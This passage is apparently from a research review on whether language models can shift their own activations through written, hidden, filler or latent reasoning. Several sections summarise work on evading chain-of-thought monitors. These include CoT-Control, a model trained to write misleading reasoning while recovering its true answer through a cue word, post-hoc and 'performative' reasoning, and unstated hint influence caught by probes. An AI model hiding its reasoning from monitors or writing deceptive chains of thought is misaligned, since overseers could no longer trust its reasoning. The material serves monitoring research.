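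If a subject can change how it processes a sentence, the effect would show up in its susceptibility and not add to the excess, because the subject would do this whoever wrote the sentence.

Two of the five models moved their own readouts considerably. The table sets these shifts beside the results for the same models when Baldelli and colleagues fixed the sentence, and beside two facts about how they wrote:

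| Model | Shift in own readouts, free writing | Objective difference, fixed sentence | Turns with a valid sentence | Repeated its previous sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 24 points | 0.4 points | 99.4% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 points | 1.8 points | 99.8% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | within 1 point of zero | within 0.2 points of zero | 95.0% | 14.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | within 1 point of zero | within 0.2 points of zero | 95.4% | 1.8% |
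| OLMo-3.1-32B | within 1 point of zero | within 0.2 points of zero | 93.1% | 0.0% |

The two columns of shifts aren't quite comparable, because an objective difference adds up the shifts under both objectives and the figures for free writing do not. The true gap between the two tasks is therefore probably larger than it looks. The ranking of the two models also reverses between the tasks. Gemma-4-31B did better when it could choose its words but barely moved its activations when the sentence was fixed. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that is good at choosing words evidently isn't guaranteed to be much good at changing how it processes a fixed sentence.

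### How much the missing excess proves

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B moved the other models' readouts about as far as their own, and no model had a diagonal excess significantly above zero. There is therefore no evidence here that a model is better at moving its own readouts than a comparable model would be. Most of the readouts were hard to guess from the text, but two writers still learned from the scores which sentences moved the readouts.

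These two models may have succeeded by repeating sentences that had just scored well, since they were the most likely to repeat their previous sentence word for word. This is a sensible tactic, and it requires only the scores in the conversation. However, the repetition rates pool sessions with real and random scores, so they don't show that repetition caused the success. GPT-OSS-20B also repeated itself fairly often, without success.

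The grid also limits how much a change in processing can have contributed to the large shifts in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Their readouts did not shift when Mistral-Small-3.2-24B or OLMo-3.1-32B wrote the sentences. If the two models had produced their large shifts by processing sentences differently, their readouts should have shifted then too. This fits the small effects they showed on fixed sentences.

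Baldelli and colleagues claim only that learning from the conversation explains at least part of the shifts, and they are right to be cautious. When one model writes for a different model, the measured shifts scatter around the formula's predictions. The shifts for models writing for themselves fall within that scatter, on both sides of the predictions, so the test could have missed a self-writing advantage of a few points. The formula also assumes that the writer's competence and the subject's susceptibility add up. If a good writer shifts an easily moved subject by less than the sum, the formula will overpredict how far a model that is both can shift its own readouts, which could hide a real advantage.

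A writer might also use its own activations in a way that helps with every subject. To raise another model's sentiment score, for example, it could gauge from its own activations how positive a draft sounds, and its judgement would probably hold for the other model too. Under the formula, this would count as competence. The result is therefore evidence against an advantage from information that only the subject has. A model might still use its activations when it chooses words, but they would give it no information that another capable model could not supply.

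The scores also came from the sentence the writer had just written, whereas reasoning tokens would have to change the activations on some later text, such as the copied sentence about a crowded bus. Earlier sentences stayed in the conversation, but the experiment doesn't separate their influence from that of the newest one. So it is unclear how much of a 24-point shift would remain if the model wrote its chosen words first and the experimenters then scored a fixed sentence.

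### How freely models choose their reasoning

A one-sentence reply can be about almost anything, but reasoning has to help with the task, and models tend to write it in a habitual way. A model that can't write its reasoning differently may be unable to use it to produce a target activation, even if it can identify what the reasoning should contain.

Researchers have measured this freedom by giving models instructions about their reasoning, separate from the question they have to answer. Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) introduced one such test, CoT-Control, in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*. They wanted to know whether a model could hide things from a monitor that reads its reasoning. It is difficult to get a model to try this on purpose, so they tested ordinary instructions, such as to avoid a word or to write in a given style. *The First Few Tokens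 Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reports that models mostly failed to follow these instructions in their reasoning but followed them readily in their final answers. Larger models did better. Kwon and colleagues also found much less control over reasoning than over answers with their benchmark, ReasonIF.

Van Deventer and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. They chose eight instructions of three types and attached them to multiple-choice questions:

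- **Suppression:** avoid the first person, or leave out a given word.
- **Addition:** begin every sentence with a marker, end every sentence with one, or number the sentences.
- **Style:** write in Spanish, in capitals, or in leetspeak (which replaces letters with digits).

With the instruction alone, Qwen3-32B averaged 0.078 and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think averaged 0.029 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, averaged about 0.50, so the inability is not universal.

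Most of the failures occurred at the start of the reasoning. For four of the instructions, a single token is enough to show whether the model has broken the rule. About 98% or more of the failed responses to these instructions broke it with the first word. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think almost always open their reasoning with "Okay", which is neither in capitals nor numbered. Qwen3-32B gave this word a probability of 99.89% without an instruction and 99.40% with one.

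In every combination of model and task that Van Deventer and colleagues checked, the instruction raised the probability of openings that would have complied with it. But their combined probability was still below 0.25%, so the models almost never wrote one. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the models had ignored the instruction.

When Van Deventer and colleagues kept the models from starting in their usual way and showed them an example of compliant reasoning, average compliance rose to 0.490 in Qwen3-32B and 0.374 in OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. Much of the models' apparent inability to comply was therefore difficulty getting started. The researchers also cite work in which a little fine-tuning, or stronger prompts and demonstrations, raised compliance. Low scores on these benchmarks thus reflect how models reason by default more than what they can write.

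A compliant opening helped a lot with many of the addition and style instructions but made comparatively little difference to suppression, where the model had to leave out a word. Across twelve models, those that did well on one addition or style task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. The correlation between the two suppression tasks was 0.74, while the correlation between suppression and the other tasks averaged −0.29. Twelve models are too few to establish these relationships firmly, but the results give little reason to treat control over reasoning as a single ability.

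### Following an instruction and moving a readout

A model's failure to control its chain of thought on benchmarks doesn't show that it can't use the chain to change its activations. To move a readout of its activations this way, a model has to find text that moves it and then write that text in its chain. The benchmarks test only whether the model can write the requested text, and mostly in formats that go against its habits.

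If the target is a named concept, the model may not have to change how it usually writes. It can open with "Okay, the user wants me to think about bread", which already puts the word into the context, and then go on to discuss loaves and ovens. A model could therefore score close to zero for writing in capitals and still raise its bread readout considerably through reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues similarly point out, in discussing monitoring, that a model can add misleading information to its reasoning without changing how it begins.

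When a model's target is an unexplained score, the hard part is likely to be finding text that raises it. In Experiment 1, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B wrote a sentence of the required length on at least 93% of turns, but moved their own readouts by no more than a point. They wrote these sentences in replies, but there is no obvious reason why writing them as reasoning would make it easier for a model to work out what raises the score.

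Researchers have tested how well models follow instructions about their reasoning far more often than they have tested how well models write reasoning that produces a target activation. Baldelli and colleagues come closest to the second kind of test, in sessions where a model reasons before a fixed sentence.

The benchmarks are probably most informative about lowering a readout. A model that writes "I must not think about bread" in its reasoning puts the word "bread" into text that every later token can attend to. To avoid this, it has to leave the word out, which is what the word-omission task tests. An average over all eight instructions would be a poor guide here, because a model's results on capitals, Spanish and numbered sentences are weak evidence of whether it can omit a word.

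## Visible, hidden, empty and wordless reasoning

A model can reason in words that it chooses and then processes like any other text, but it can also do extra computation before its answer without choosing any words. An experimenter can insert dots or numbers before the answer, and some research models pass a vector from one step to the next instead of writing a word. The mode of reasoning therefore affects whether a change in activations has to go through the model's words and how much a reader can learn from the transcript.

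### A scratchpad in the reply

In the simplest mode, the reasoning is part of the reply. A model told to think about bread might write a paragraph about loaves and then copy the bus sentence underneath. The user can read the paragraph, and it normally stays in the conversation because each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, as Anthropic's *Context windows* describes. Any effect the paragraph has on the activations on the bus sentence comes through the words the model wrote.

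A scratchpad in the reply counts as part of the answer. Models follow instructions about their answers far better than instructions about their reasoning, so they can probably control what they write in such a scratchpad better than what they write in a separate reasoning channel, although the benchmarks did not test this.

A reader who sees every word of a model's reasoning can still misjudge what the words do for the model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on school arithmetic, rewarding it for answering correctly and for writing reasoning that led an untrained model to the wrong answer. The trained model learned to give the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for something false. The untrained model followed the false argument, while the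 trained model apparently used the cue word to return to its earlier answer. Because this behaviour was deliberately trained, it is little evidence of how often ordinary models do such things.

### The same mechanism with the text withheld

Most current reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate channel. For GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI's description of the response format lists three channels: "analysis" for the chain of thought, "final" for the answer, and "commentary" for most tool calls. The model writes its reasoning as ordinary text and generates the channel labels itself, as special tokens in the same stream. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's blog post, explains that a parser detects the analysis label and sends the text after it to a separate output.

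The parser only affects what people see. Every reasoning token remains in the model's context, and the answer's tokens attend to it as they would to a scratchpad in the reply.

Claude's reasoning reaches the user's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next message. Anthropic's server decrypts the block and puts the original reasoning into the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a loophole let users get Claude to print this reasoning by editing the conversation before the block. A model can print only what it has access to, so the encryption hid the reasoning from the user but not from Claude. For its newest models, Anthropic now checks that nothing before the block has changed.

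Users usually see a summary instead. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a different model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. Many Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. OpenAI also offers summaries on request and withholds the raw text. A summary might leave out the one sentence about bread that changed a readout, and replacing the original reasoning with the summary would produce different activations because the words are different.

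People who run an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* presents the raw reasoning as material for analysis and safety research, but advises developers not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful content. Outside researchers need open weights to record activations, so hidden reasoning is seldom an added obstacle for them. It matters more to someone who has access only to a hosted model and wants to know what led to an answer.

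### What "reasoning off" means

Developers let users adjust how much a model reasons, but the available settings vary, even within one family. The table below is current as of October 2026. The entries for hosted models come from Anthropic's page on thinking and from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and *Using GPT-6*. For Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba, the entry on earlier turns comes from a secondhand account, Volcengine's *ChatML vs Harmony*.

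| Models | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | The settings are low, medium and high | Software should drop it after a final answer |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Yes on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra; no on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Left out by default before GPT-5.6; included by default in GPT-5.6 |
| Claude | Yes on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8; on Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 only at high effort or below; no on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Kept by default from Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 onwards; removed in older models |
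| Qwen3 | Yes (Aoki and colleagues did so in their feedback experiments) | Removed |

Some of the strongest hosted models can't be run with reasoning turned off. Claude models from version 4.6 on also reject a prefilled reply, so an experimenter can't skip the reasoning by supplying the start of the answer.

Even where reasoning can be switched on or off, the switch also changes other tokens that the model processes. In GPT-OSS, the reasoning level is a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high". Anthropic writes the thinking configuration and the effort level into the prompt. *What Is Reasoning* describes how DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek models, turns thinking off by starting the reply with the marker that closes the reasoning. The model's activations can therefore differ between the two settings before it has written any reasoning, which matters for any comparison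 between them.

Turning thinking on or off does not guarantee whether a model will reason, so an experimenter has to check what the model produced. With adaptive thinking, the usual mode in current Claude models, the model may skip its reasoning on an easy request. Copying a sentence about a bus is very easy, so a model might do it without reasoning even with thinking turned on. Conversely, *What Is Reasoning* reports that older models with thinking disabled sometimes moved their reasoning into calls to a command-line tool, where they printed their thoughts to a destination that discards all text.

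### What remains at the next turn

Reasoning can affect later activations only while it is in the context. In GPT-OSS, it normally stays there until the model has given its final answer, and the software should then remove it before adding the user's next message. If the model calls a tool before answering, the reasoning has to stay, because the model will continue from it when the result arrives.

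Software outside the model has to remove the earlier reasoning, and it can make mistakes. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, includes a function to remove it. According to vLLM's documentation, OpenAI's library drops the reasoning when the latest assistant message is a final answer, but fails to do so in some longer conversations where the client has sent back reasoning from several earlier turns. Two laboratories running the same weights on the same conversation could therefore give the model different contexts.

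Removing the reasoning also changes the activations on the text that stays. The answer's tokens attended to the reasoning as the model wrote them, so their cached states depend on it. Once the reasoning is gone, the software has to recompute those states. According to Anthropic's documentation, dropping a block of reasoning changes the cached prefix from that point on. After removal, the answer has the activations it would have had if someone had pasted it there, and the reasoning can influence the conversation only through what the model wrote in its answer.

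Whether the software keeps earlier reasoning could matter a lot in a long feedback experiment. Suppose that at turn 5 a model works out in its reasoning that sentences about old libraries score well. If the software removes earlier reasoning, the model loses that note at turn 6 and has to infer the pattern again from the sentences and scores in the conversation. If the software keeps it, the model can build on its notes, but text about libraries also accumulates in the context, and its presence alone may shift the readout.

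All of OpenAI's hosted models used to discard reasoning between turns, according to an older version of its guide *Reasoning models*. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began keeping reasoning by default, and Anthropic made a similar change starting with Claude Opus 4.5. Developers can override the default on some models. But neither company lets users move reasoning freely. On its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI removes a reasoning item if the user has edited the text before it, much as Anthropic's check does. An experimenter who wants to put the same chain of reasoning after two different instructions therefore needs a model with open weights.

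### Dots, numbers and the names of animals

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens placed before an answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The model runs all its layers at each one and can attend to the question. The cached states at these tokens can therefore hold results that the model later uses to produce the answer, even though the tokens are the same for every question.

Filler lets the model do more computation, but not more steps in sequence. Words the model writes can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, but filler that someone else supplies can't, so no chain of computation can pass through more layers than the model has. Extra dots should therefore help mainly with work that a model can do in parallel.

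Early results, as Baherwani and colleagues summarise them, were consistent with this. Pfau and colleagues found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that filler improved performance on tasks with parallel parts, but only in models trained to use it. Goyal and colleagues (2023) added pause tokens, whose vectors are learned during training. These also helped, but not when they were added to standard pretrained models only at test time.

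More recent models can benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that an early test found no gain when full stops replaced the written reasoning of commercial models. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, later obtained gains with Claude and Gemini models. With 300 counting tokens before the answer, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require chaining three facts rose from 18% to 34%. *Reading Between the Dots* also reports that gains grow with the length of the filler, then level off and decline when the filler is very long.

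Fillers can affect smaller models too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) describes tests of six fillers on multiple-choice questions, in models that included Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. Smaller models tended to gain more. The largest gain was 12.4 percentage points, but this was the best result among many combinations of model, filler and length, so it overstates the gain one should usually expect. Using more than 64 padding tokens, which software uses to fill unused space, severely lowered accuracy in every model except Llama 3.1 8B.

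### A broader test of filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and open-weight ones such as DeepSeek V3.2. They used three tasks:

- multiplying two four-digit numbers;
- working out expressions with five to seven nested operations;
- counting the distinct variables that a short piece of code assigns.

The 17 types of filler ranged from counting and the digits of pi to lists of animals and random tokens. Each type was one fixed sequence, the same for every problem, so it could not contain hints. The prompt usually began with ten solved examples, each with filler between the question and the answer. The baseline used the same examples without filler. The experimenters wrote the filler and then "Answer:" into the model's reply, which kept the model from reasoning in words. All settings within a task used the same 1,000 problems.

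The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models, without filler and after counting from 1 to 100:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Change | Multiplication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | +11.2 | 71.8 → 81.8 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | +10.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | +8.7 | 61.0 → 65.8 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | −1.8 | 70.6 → 77.9 | +7.3 |
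| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | −1.3 | 69.6 → 69.2 | −0.4 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | +1.5 | 42.2 → 39.2 | −3.0 |

The largest gain Baherwani and colleagues report is 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have gained far more, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, but its interface did not let the experimenters write part of the reply, so they had to request the filler, and they warn of selection effects. The margin of error on the 91.7% supports their warning, because it is more than twice as wide as it would be with as many responses as in the baseline, which suggests that only about a fifth as many counted. If, for example, the model produced the filler more often on easy problems, measured accuracy would rise even if filler had no effect.

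Written reasoning on the same problems helps much more than filler. Still, the gains from filler for Opus 4.5 are too large to be noise, and almost every type of filler helped it somewhat. Filler also helped Opus 4.5 follow an extra instruction that depended on a property of the answer, without making its ordinary answers less accurate. Training Qwen3-235B to use filler mostly failed. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences for certain fillers, such as fruits and colours, but no advantage that lasted at test time.

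### Why filler helps

The obvious explanation is that the model works on the problem while it processes the filler, and some evidence supports this. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answer in the variable-counting task from Qwen3-235B's activations, averaged over the filler. From layer 15 on, the probes did better when the filler was a list of animals than when it was Fibonacci numbers. The animal list also raised the model's accuracy a lot, while Fibonacci numbers raised it only a little. But as they point out, a probe can find information that the model never uses.

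They also replaced the activations on the Fibonacci numbers with those from the run with animals. Doing this anywhere in the lowest 30 or so of the model's 94 layers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. They infer that the benefit arises in early layers. That inference seems too strong, because replacing the activations on all the filler tokens at the very bottom is equivalent to replacing the tokens themselves, which must recover the whole difference.

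Other findings don't fit the explanation. Without solved examples in the prompt, the kinds of filler that helped Qwen3-235B most at multiplication were the ones that hurt it with ten examples, and vice versa. If filler only provided room to compute, its content should matter less, and the examples shouldn't reverse its effect. For Qwen3.5-397B, filler made of word lists acted as a cue to drop the short answer format and write at length, which reduced accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero.

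In the clearest counterexample, Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, and it still improved accuracy on multiplication without examples. The model can't have been multiplying at those positions, because they had no access to the numbers. Perhaps the filler shifted the positions of later tokens or spread attention differently. Shi and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, attribute such gains to shifts in the activations of the feed-forward layers and reproduced them by intervening on the model directly. So filler probably works in more than one way, and an increase in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model did hidden computation on the question.

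These experiments all measure answers, not a readout on later text. They don't test whether filler would help a model change a readout, but the architecture allows it. A model told to think about bread could represent bread at every dot, then attend to those states when processing the bus sentence. In the copying experiments, the effect was strongest on punctuation and on words such as "the", and a row of dots is all punctuation. If the experimenter supplies the dots, any such change would happen without words the model chose. A model that writes the dots itself at least decides to write them and how many to write, although nothing in them is about bread.

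### Feeding back a vector where a word would go

In latent reasoning, a model does its intermediate steps without producing tokens at all. The best-known design is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A second design, CODI (Shen and colleagues, 2025), uses much the same loop. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes how they run:

1. A special token marks the beginning of the latent reasoning.
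2. The model runs through its layers and arrives at a final vector for the current position.
3. An ordinary model would now turn this vector into scores and pick a word. Here, the vector itself becomes the input at the next position.
4. After a preset number of such steps, the model goes back to writing words.

In the notation used earlier, r(t, 0) is the vector that enters at the bottom of the stack at position t. Let L be the last layer and E the lookup table for tokens. The two kinds of step are then

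ordinary step: r(t, 0) = E(s_t)

latent step: r(t, 0) = g(r(t−1, L))

This is the update rule from *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) in different symbols. In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged, while in CODI it is a small trained network with two layers. Later tokens attend to the latent positions as they do to words.

Each latent step feeds the last layer's output from the previous step into the first layer. Ten latent steps can therefore carry one line of computation through all the layers ten times, which filler can't do. Written reasoning can do this too, but it passes only one word back to the first layer each time. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 2,000 16-bit numbers can hold 32,000 bits, though a model surely uses far fewer.

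Models have to learn to work this way. Coconut's training begins with written solutions and replaces their steps with latent ones, stage by stage, until no written steps are left. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI trains the model to produce the right answer and to match the internal states of a teacher that reasons in words. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that the training does not directly prescribe what the latent vectors should be, so they need not resemble the vector of any word.

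### What the vectors encode

Researchers can translate a latent vector into words by checking which tokens would score highest if the model were about to write one from that vector. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* describes earlier, preliminary evidence from math problems that a model had answered correctly. The result of an intermediate step often appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens, and the numbers used in that step appeared among the ten input tokens that received the most attention. The paper also reports that Liang and Pan (2026) found intermediate results in tasks that chain fewer than three facts.

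This suggests that latent reasoning sometimes follows steps a person would recognise, at least on short problems. But a list of five or ten tokens gives a researcher several chances to find the expected number, and the evidence from mathematics comes only from correct answers. Finding a number in a vector also doesn't prove that the model used it.

Latent models also differ from one another. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) follows the vectors from step to step. In Coconut they stay spread out, which the paper takes as a sign that the model keeps several lines of reasoning open at once. In CODI they settle into two clusters, and the model moves between these before it answers. The difference in geometry was measured, but the idea that Coconut keeps several lines of reasoning open is an interpretation. Testing it would require removing one of the supposed lines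 and seeing whether the answer changes in the expected way.

These findings come mainly from small models trained for the purpose. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses GPT-2, a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The findings also concern what the vectors contain, not whether a model can set them on request. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing this. In an experiment on harmful requests, the experimenters altered latent vectors so that a probe gave a lower probability that the instruction was malicious. A test of control would instead tell the model to lower the probe's score and check whether its latent vectors changed.

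### Where the equivalence with pasted text breaks down

Written and pasted text are equivalent because r(t, 0) depends only on the token at that position. At a latent step, r(t, 0) comes from the top layer at the previous position instead, and there is no token to paste. Copying the prompt and the answer into an ordinary run would leave out the latent steps, so the activations on the answer would generally differ.

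Coconut samples no words during its latent steps, so the same model, given the same prompt and number of steps, will still compute the same vectors, apart from rounding. But the vectors are harder to separate from the prompt than a written chain is. To find out what a written chain contributes, a researcher can put it after a different instruction, give it to another model, or delete a sentence. In latent reasoning, activations act on later activations without the model choosing a word in between, so the researcher would have to transplant the vectors themselves, and another model probably couldn't use them.

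Some designs lie between these modes. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes "soft" thinking, in which the model feeds back a blend of word vectors, weighted by each word's probability, instead of picking one word. The equivalence fails here too, because no single token corresponds to the blend. The paper also proposes an abstract chain of thought made of discrete tokens that are not ordinary words. A reader can't understand such a chain but can copy it, and pasting it back in reproduces the activations, because the equivalence requires only that the model write tokens, not that anyone understand them.

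| Mode | What goes back into the model | Who can read it | What stays in context | Would a change it causes pass through words the model chose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible scratchpad | The words the model wrote | Anyone who sees the reply | Normally all of it | Yes |
| Hidden channel | The words the model wrote | The developer, or whoever runs an open-weight model; users of hosted models get a summary at most | All of it until the answer is finished; after that it depends on the model and the software | Yes |
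| Filler tokens | Fixed tokens without relevant content | Anyone who sees the text, but it reveals nothing about the computation | The tokens, like other text | No, if someone else supplies them |
| Latent reasoning | The final vector of the previous step | No one directly; researchers with access to the model can decode parts of it | The cached states of the latent steps, at least while the model answers | No |

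## Whether the internal change comes before or after the written reasoning

If written reasoning causes a change in a model's activations, the change can't appear before the reasoning does. An experimenter can check the timing by measuring activations on the last token of the prompt, during the reasoning, and at its end. If a state is already present on the last prompt token, the reasoning did not produce it.

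The reverse inference, that a state appearing only at the end came from the written reasoning, is weaker. The model might have reached the same state with a row of dots in place of the words and the same amount of computation. The state may also have been present from the start, somewhere the probe didn't look.

Researchers have mostly used this test on the answers models give to questions, and the results vary with how much work the question takes.

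### Answers that are there before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and read the residual stream at the colon. Their probe direction was the average activation for questions the model later answered "yes" minus the average for those it later answered "no".

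They scored the probe by its AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" example gets a higher readout than a random "no" example. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table sets the AUCs beside the accuracy of the largest model with and without reasoning:

| Task | AUC before any reasoning, range over five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | 87.4% → 87.8% |
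| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | 89.8% → 88.6% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | 77.8% → 89.0% |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. On the other tasks, it could mostly predict the model's answer before the model wrote anything.

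The probe must have picked up something about the answer the model was leaning toward, even when that answer was wrong. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, but the probe still predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that tracked the correct answer would have been wrong about a third of the time.

Even if a model has an answer before it writes its reasoning, text that contradicts the answer can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a planted mistake, more than half of the answers to the anachronism questions changed in every model.

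Cox and colleagues also added the probe direction to the activations to push the model towards the opposite answer. This changed more answers than adding perpendicular vectors of the same length, and one model defended its new answer by falsely writing that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Because they added the vector at every token after the prompt, the result shows that the direction affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the state at the colon does. Neither kind of vector changed many answers in a reasoning model they also tested.

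Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar for decisions about whether to call a tool. A probe could decode some of these decisions before the first reasoning token. Steering along the decision direction changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning that followed often rationalised the new decision.

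### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the much longer chains of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions were multiple-choice. Some came from MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, and others from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

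- **Attention probe:** a trained classifier that learns which of the tokens so far to weight most, and predicts the answer from their combined activations.
- **Forced answering:** the experimenters cut the reasoning off and made the model choose a letter at once.
- **Text monitor:** Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and named the answer the model seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if there was no sign of one.

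On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one answer was at least 90% from start to finish. In one example, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% as soon as the prompt ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

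On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller difference between the benchmarks. The GPQA probes had been trained on MMLU, which might have made them worse at early detection, but forced answering needs no training and also improved gradually from near chance.

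Difficulty also depends on the model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on the MMLU questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

The comparison with the monitor is less informative than it looks, because the monitor's prompt forbade it to solve the question and told it to say "N/A" when in doubt. A low score early in the chain therefore means the model hadn't stated its answer yet, but a capable reader might still have guessed it from the question. This limitation matters for claims about hidden information. It doesn't affect the test of whether the internal change comes before the written reasoning, which depends on the early readings from the probe and forced answering.

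Boppana and colleagues tried linear probes, which read one token at a time. These correctly predicted 32% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU, against 88% for the attention probe and about 28% for chance. An attention probe trained on random labels also stayed at chance, so the successful probe wasn't computing the answers itself. Evidently the model doesn't store its answer at every token, and an experimenter who reads a single token may miss a state stored at another.

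### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) probed before and after the chain for a subtler state, the influence of a hint. They added one of three hints to multiple-choice questions: an expert's opinion, an earlier reply in the model's own name, or a metadata tag that marked one option as correct. Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B answered each question with and without the hint. The reasoning counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if the model would have picked that option anyway, and resistant if the model kept its own answer. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded every chain containing a word such as "hint" or "expert".

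Before the model had written anything, a probe on the last layer could separate the motivated cases from all the others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. Probes were also compared with a text monitor on the narrower task of telling motivated cases from aligned ones. The answer doesn't help with this task, because the model gives the hinted answer in both. The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the prompt, the whole chain and the answer. The early probe did about as well as the monitor, although it was applied before the chain was written. A probe at the end of the chain did better than the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama.

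The early probe might be detecting how unsure the model is about the question, since an unsure model is more likely to follow any hint. Its result therefore doesn't show that the models had decided to follow the hint before they began to reason. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the prompt text would help separate these explanations, but Mirtaheri and Belkin compared it only with a monitor that read the finished chain of thought. The probes also had an advantage over that monitor, GPT-5-nano, because they were trained on labelled cases from the same model, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A stronger or specially trained monitor might close some of the gap.

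Another of their results shows that probing at the wrong points in the chain can mislead. They trained probes to recover which option an expert's hint had named when Qwen answered MMLU questions. At layer 20, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. The hint stayed in the context throughout, so the model could still attend to it. The model seems to have stopped encoding the hint in the current token's activations, then retrieved it as the answer approached. An experimenter who had probed only the middle and the end would have concluded that the reasoning built up the state.

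### Suspicions that never reach the text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method, which uses two adapted copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation close to the original.

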